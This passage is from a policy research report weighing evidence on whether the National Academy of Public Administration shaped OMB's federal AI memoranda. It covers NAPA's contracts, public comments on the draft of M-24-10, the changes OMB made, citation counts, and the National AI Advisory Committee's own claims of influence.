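Studies for clients are NAPA's main business. In fiscal year 2024, contracts brought in 76% of its $8.9 million revenue. NAPA completed 13 studies that year and had seven more in progress, and none of the 20 was about governing AI. NAPA started at least one of them, on election administration, without an outside client.

A few of the commissioned studies were close to AI policy. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had NAPA organise listening sessions on cybersecurity jobs and training and recommend an approach to partnerships with companies. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for a review of its own IT division, including staffing and responsibilities. Congress ordered a study of drone research partnerships. Federal clients therefore trusted NAPA with technology work, though mostly on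 questions of staffing, organisation and partnerships.

The count of zero covers only one of the eight fiscal years from 2019 to 2026. That year is the most useful for the 2024 memoranda, but its count cannot show whether an agency paid for AI advice in time to affect the December 2020 order or the April 2025 memoranda.

NAPA later took on a study of AI for Google. *Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Municipal Economies*, NAPA's two-page project overview, says its team would "support Google" with a twelve-month examination of how AI affects city economies. The overview does not give a price. The team planned case studies, a white paper and a "readiness framework" for local governments, under a five-member advisory group. One member, Nick Hart, had worked on budgets and programmes at OMB from 2009 to 2017.

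The final report was due by 30 November 2025, almost eight months after OMB issued M-25-21 and M-25-22. M-26-04 followed eleven days after the deadline, but it concerns political neutrality in language models, which has little to do with city economies. The study could eventually affect how mayors and city managers use AI, but it is poor evidence of influence on federal rules because its client was a company and its intended readers were local officials.

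### NAPA's AI work in 2025 and 2026

NAPA's more recent writing on AI is broader and less closely tied to the rules agencies must follow. After a conference on the future of government, apparently in late 2025, NAPA published an essay imagining laws that adjust themselves, such as environmental limits that tighten when pollution rises, with human leaders approving the changes. As next steps, the essay proposed collecting examples of innovation, surveying citizens and public servants, and designing pilot projects, partly with help from public policy schools, but it proposed no changes to OMB's memoranda. It cited OMB's 2024 inventory of nearly 1,800 uses of AI across 37 agencies, so NAPA was again relying on the government for information about federal AI.

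The four items NAPA posted on its news page between 12 February and 3 March 2026 covered climate resilience in Maryland, constitutional checks and balances, nominations for new Fellows, and management methods at the Selective Service System, which registers men for a possible military draft. That autumn NAPA elected 64 Fellows, according to UGA Today's *UGA gains two National Academy of Public Administration Fellows* (2026), up from 42 the year before. A larger membership probably gives NAPA more contacts in government, but the new Fellows joined well after OMB issued the memoranda now in force.

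## Public comments and citations of NAPA's reports

OMB published its draft of M-24-10 on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and accepted comments from anyone until 5 December. NAPA could therefore send its AI advice to the people writing the rules without having a contact in the White House.

### Who commented on the draft of M-24-10

OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) included eight questions for the public, some of them the kind that clients pay NAPA to answer. OMB asked whether the role it had designed for Chief AI Officers was flexible enough for agencies of different sizes and budgets. It also asked what kinds of coordination that agencies could copy when setting up a body to govern AI, and whether they should create a new body or expand the role of an existing one.

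The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) probably did not submit a comment in response to the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) request for comments on AI. NAPA's annual report for fiscal year 2024 covers the whole comment period and mentions no such comment. It does list an online episode called "AI, Chatbots, Comments, and Public Rule-making", which NAPA and GovExec scheduled for 4 December 2023, the day before OMB's deadline.

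An individual Fellow may well have commented, since many Fellows work at universities, companies and nonprofits that follow federal technology policy. NAPA would have no reason to report what a Fellow wrote for another employer. The public docket also omits a few submissions that OMB held back because they contained details such as social security numbers or because the sender had withdrawn them. A Fellow's comment would be evidence of NAPA's influence only if it drew on NAPA's work.

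The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal civil service, did comment. *Max Stier's public comments on OMB's "Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management"* (Stier 2023) gives the submission date as 6 December, a day after the deadline, although OMB had turned down requests for more time. Either OMB accepted the comment anyway or the Partnership recorded the date it posted its own copy.

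Some other groups' requests can be traced to OMB's answers, but there is no known request from NAPA to trace. *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), from the digital rights group CDT, lists requests with the name of the organisation and the page of its comment. CDT wanted OMB to make clear that its lists of AI uses likely to affect safety or rights were not exhaustive. The Center for American Progress wanted a process for the public to propose additions. In its reply to the comments, OMB stressed that the lists did not cover every such use. It declined to create a new process, but moved the lists to an appendix to make them easier to update.

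### What OMB changed

OMB received 208 written submissions. It explained its response to them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which it released with the final memorandum on 28 March 2024. The document discusses the comments by topic and attributes them to "commenters" rather than to named organisations, so it does not show whose requests OMB accepted.

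The comments changed the memorandum. Many commenters thought agencies could not put the minimum risk practices in place by 1 August 2024, and OMB moved the deadline to 1 December. Others worried Chief AI Officers would have too much freedom to waive the practices, so OMB required the officers to certify every waiver annually and publish a summary of each with the reasons for it. After requests for more openness, OMB added a section requiring agencies to share their custom-built AI code, with some exceptions.

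OMB kept versions of the last two changes in M-25-21, so public comments influenced the rules now in force. Based on the record, the idea for the waiver summaries appears to have come from a source other than NAPA.

Some of the subjects NAPA had raised in 2020, when it wanted a moratorium on facial recognition, came up again in the comments. Some commenters asked OMB to prohibit uses of AI such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, but OMB refused to ban any. It did add advice on buying biometric systems, including checks on how accurately they match identities, and it added more kinds of biometric identification to its list of uses presumed to affect people's rights.

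A few commenters asked OMB to apply its risk requirements to federally funded programmes that states and localities run. OMB replied that federal financial assistance was outside the memorandum's scope. That scope also excluded NAPA's proposal, which was to use programme money to encourage the adoption of AI rather than to impose conditions on it.

Statutes also limited what commenters could change. One commenter considered OMB's definition of AI too narrow, but OMB kept it to match the AI in Government Act. Some commenters objected that publishing agencies' compliance plans could help attackers, and OMB answered that the same act required publication.

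OMB added encouragement for agencies' AI governance boards to consult outside experts, and NAPA could offer to be one of them. Any influence it gained that way would be limited to how a single agency applied the rules.

### Later requests for comment

On 29 March 2024, the day after issuing M-24-10, OMB published its *Request for Information* (2024), which sought views on buying AI. OMB issued the resulting memorandum, M-24-18, in September. NAPA probably did not respond to this request either, since its annual report also covers these months and lists no response.

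There is less evidence for 2025. That February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited ideas for the AI Action Plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses, about 48 times as many as OMB had received on its draft. The Partnership for Public Service (2025) submitted its comments on 13 March, two days before the deadline. NAPA may also have responded, but there is no good evidence either way.

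With so many responses, it would be hard to show that any one of them mattered. The think tank IFP used AI to extract the recommendations from all of them into a searchable database. If NAPA's proposals matched the plan, though, a search would probably show that other organisations had made them too. The responses are also weak evidence of influence on the rules for agencies, because the request was about the action plan, which the White House published in July 2025, and OMB issued M-25-21 only 19 days after the comment period closed.

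OSTP (2025) later asked for comments by 27 October on which regulations and other agency actions the government should change to promote AI. The Partnership for Public Service (2025) commented again, on 24 October. It is also unclear whether NAPA commented on this request, but any response would have come more than six months after M-25-21.

According to GAO, the AI in Government Act requires OMB to update its AI guidance by 3 April 2027 and every two years after that until 2037. If OMB publishes a draft for comment, as it did in 2023, NAPA will have another chance to give its advice publicly.

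### Where OMB cites NAPA, and where it does not

The table counts references to NAPA, by its full name or web address (napawash.org), in the text and footnotes of documents from OMB and two other federal bodies.

| Document | Part counted | References to NAPA | Subject of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-23-15, on organisational health (April 2023) | Pages 1–6 | 1 | Organisational health, not AI |
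| Request for comments on the draft of M-24-10 (November 2023) | All | 0 | None |
| M-24-10 (March 2024) | Pages 1–15 | 0 | None |
| OMB's reply to the comments (March 2024) | All but the last page | 0 | None |
| The National AI Advisory Committee's summary of its impact | All | 0 | None |
| GAO's table of AI oversight and advisory groups (September 2025) | All | 0 | None |

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the memorandum M-24-10 by then OMB director Shalanda Young, cites laws, executive orders, OMB's own circulars and memoranda, and other government documents in its first fifteen pages. Those pages cite no think tank, university or company, so the lack of NAPA citations does not show that NAPA had less influence than other outside advisers.

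OMB also uses outside work without naming the source. In its reply to the comments, for example, it defended its requirements on vendors' data by saying "research has shown" that flawed training data affect how well an AI system works.

But OMB does sometimes cite NAPA. In April 2023, less than a year before M-24-10, Young (2023) told agencies in *Measuring, Monitoring, and Improving Organizational Health and Organizational Performance* to track the health and performance of their major operating units. She wrote that "academic, nonprofit, and private-sector literature" supported the concept. The only example in the footnote is NAPA's January 2018 white paper.

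The evidence of NAPA's influence here goes beyond the footnote, which officials could have added after deciding what to do. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023) traced the memorandum's history and found that OMB had drawn on NAPA's white paper, a study of management quality by two researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, and advice from a group of current and former federal executives. Young pointed out that the government's existing performance framework required reviews only at the level of the whole agency. NAPA had proposed filling this gap by extending the framework to the health of individual units.

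The IBM Center is not neutral, because it published the Illinois study, co-sponsored the executives' group and works with NAPA on another project. But its account fits the footnote and NAPA's own report that OMB officials had talked with Fellows before the white paper. The connection also appears on the government's performance website, which described the guide to organisational health by the National Academy of Public Administration (2024) as continuing the work of the 2018 review. M-23-15 is therefore a documented case of NAPA's influence, though on a subject other than AI.

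The white paper was more than five years old by then, so a long gap between NAPA's advice and a policy does not rule out a connection. The footnote also leaves out the other two sources that the IBM Center identified, which is another reason not to treat a missing citation as proof that OMB ignored a source.

OMB cited NAPA in M-23-15 but not in M-24-10, and differences between the two memos could explain why. M-24-10 carried out two statutes and an executive order, so OMB could cite legal authority for most of what it required. M-23-15 introduced OMB's own definitions of organisational health and performance, which outside literature helped to justify. Different staff probably drafted the memos as well, since the request for comments on the AI draft came from the office of the federal chief information officer, which had less reason to know NAPA's work on management. Still, OMB knew of NAPA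 and was willing to credit it by name, so the lack of any credit on AI is somewhat stronger evidence against NAPA's influence than it would be for an organisation OMB had never cited.

Academic citations of the 2019 book and the 2020 paper would be weaker evidence of influence than a footnote in a memorandum. Four of the paper's six authors worked at universities, so other scholars would probably cite it even if no one at OMB had read it.

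### The National AI Advisory Committee's claim

Unlike NAPA, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) had an official role and was one of the ten groups on GAO's 2025 list. The others include the White House science office, several committees that coordinate research, and the General Services Administration's AI Center of Excellence. NAPA could not have qualified for the list, however influential it was, because it is a private organisation. Outsiders can still serve in some of the listed groups. NAIAC's members come from universities, nonprofits and companies, and the AI Center of Excellence may take on fellows from think tanks.

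In a summary of its work, NAIAC claims that Executive Order 14110 "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations". Its first example is the designation of Chief AI Officers to coordinate agencies' use of AI.

President Biden did adopt the measure, since M-24-10 attributes the requirement for these officers to section 10.1(b) of his order. NAIAC could have recommended it, because the committee first met in May 2022, 17 months before he signed the order. But the idea also had an older source inside the government. Executive Order 13960 had already set out some of the officers' duties in 2020, before NAIAC existed. Someone revising that arrangement could have decided without outside advice that each agency needed one senior person in charge.

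The claim also comes from NAIAC itself, which has as much interest in the answer as NAPA would. By the standard applied to NAPA, it shows a resemblance and very good access, since NAIAC's job was to advise the president, but not documented influence. M-24-10 does not mention NAIAC in its first fifteen pages either, and if OMB did not credit the government's own AI advisers there, it is unsurprising that it did not credit NAPA.

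Some of NAIAC's other advice came too late to influence the order, which the president signed on 30 October 2023. According to the archive of its work, NAIAC (2025), it made its recommendations on AI literacy and on reporting harmful events that November, and one on the government's AI Safety Institute in December. In February 2024 NAIAC recommended narrowing two exceptions to the AI use case inventories, one for sensitive law enforcement uses and one for common commercial products. The next month, in M-24-10, OMB still allowed agencies to leave out uses when listing them would conflict with law or government-wide policy, but it required them to publish overall figures for those uses. This partly did what NAIAC wanted, though February was probably too late to affect a memorandum that OMB had drafted by November.

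NAPA made a similar claim in 2021 about Executive Order 13960 and the creation of NAIAC. If NAPA and NAIAC were both right, NAPA would deserve some indirect credit for President Biden's order for helping to create the committee. NAPA's claim is weaker, however, because Congress created NAIAC by statute.

In its annual report for fiscal year 2024, the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) did not claim to have influenced Executive Order 14110 or M-24-10. It did publicize its AI work that year, reporting that its online series with GovExec had won multiple awards and would run for two more seasons.
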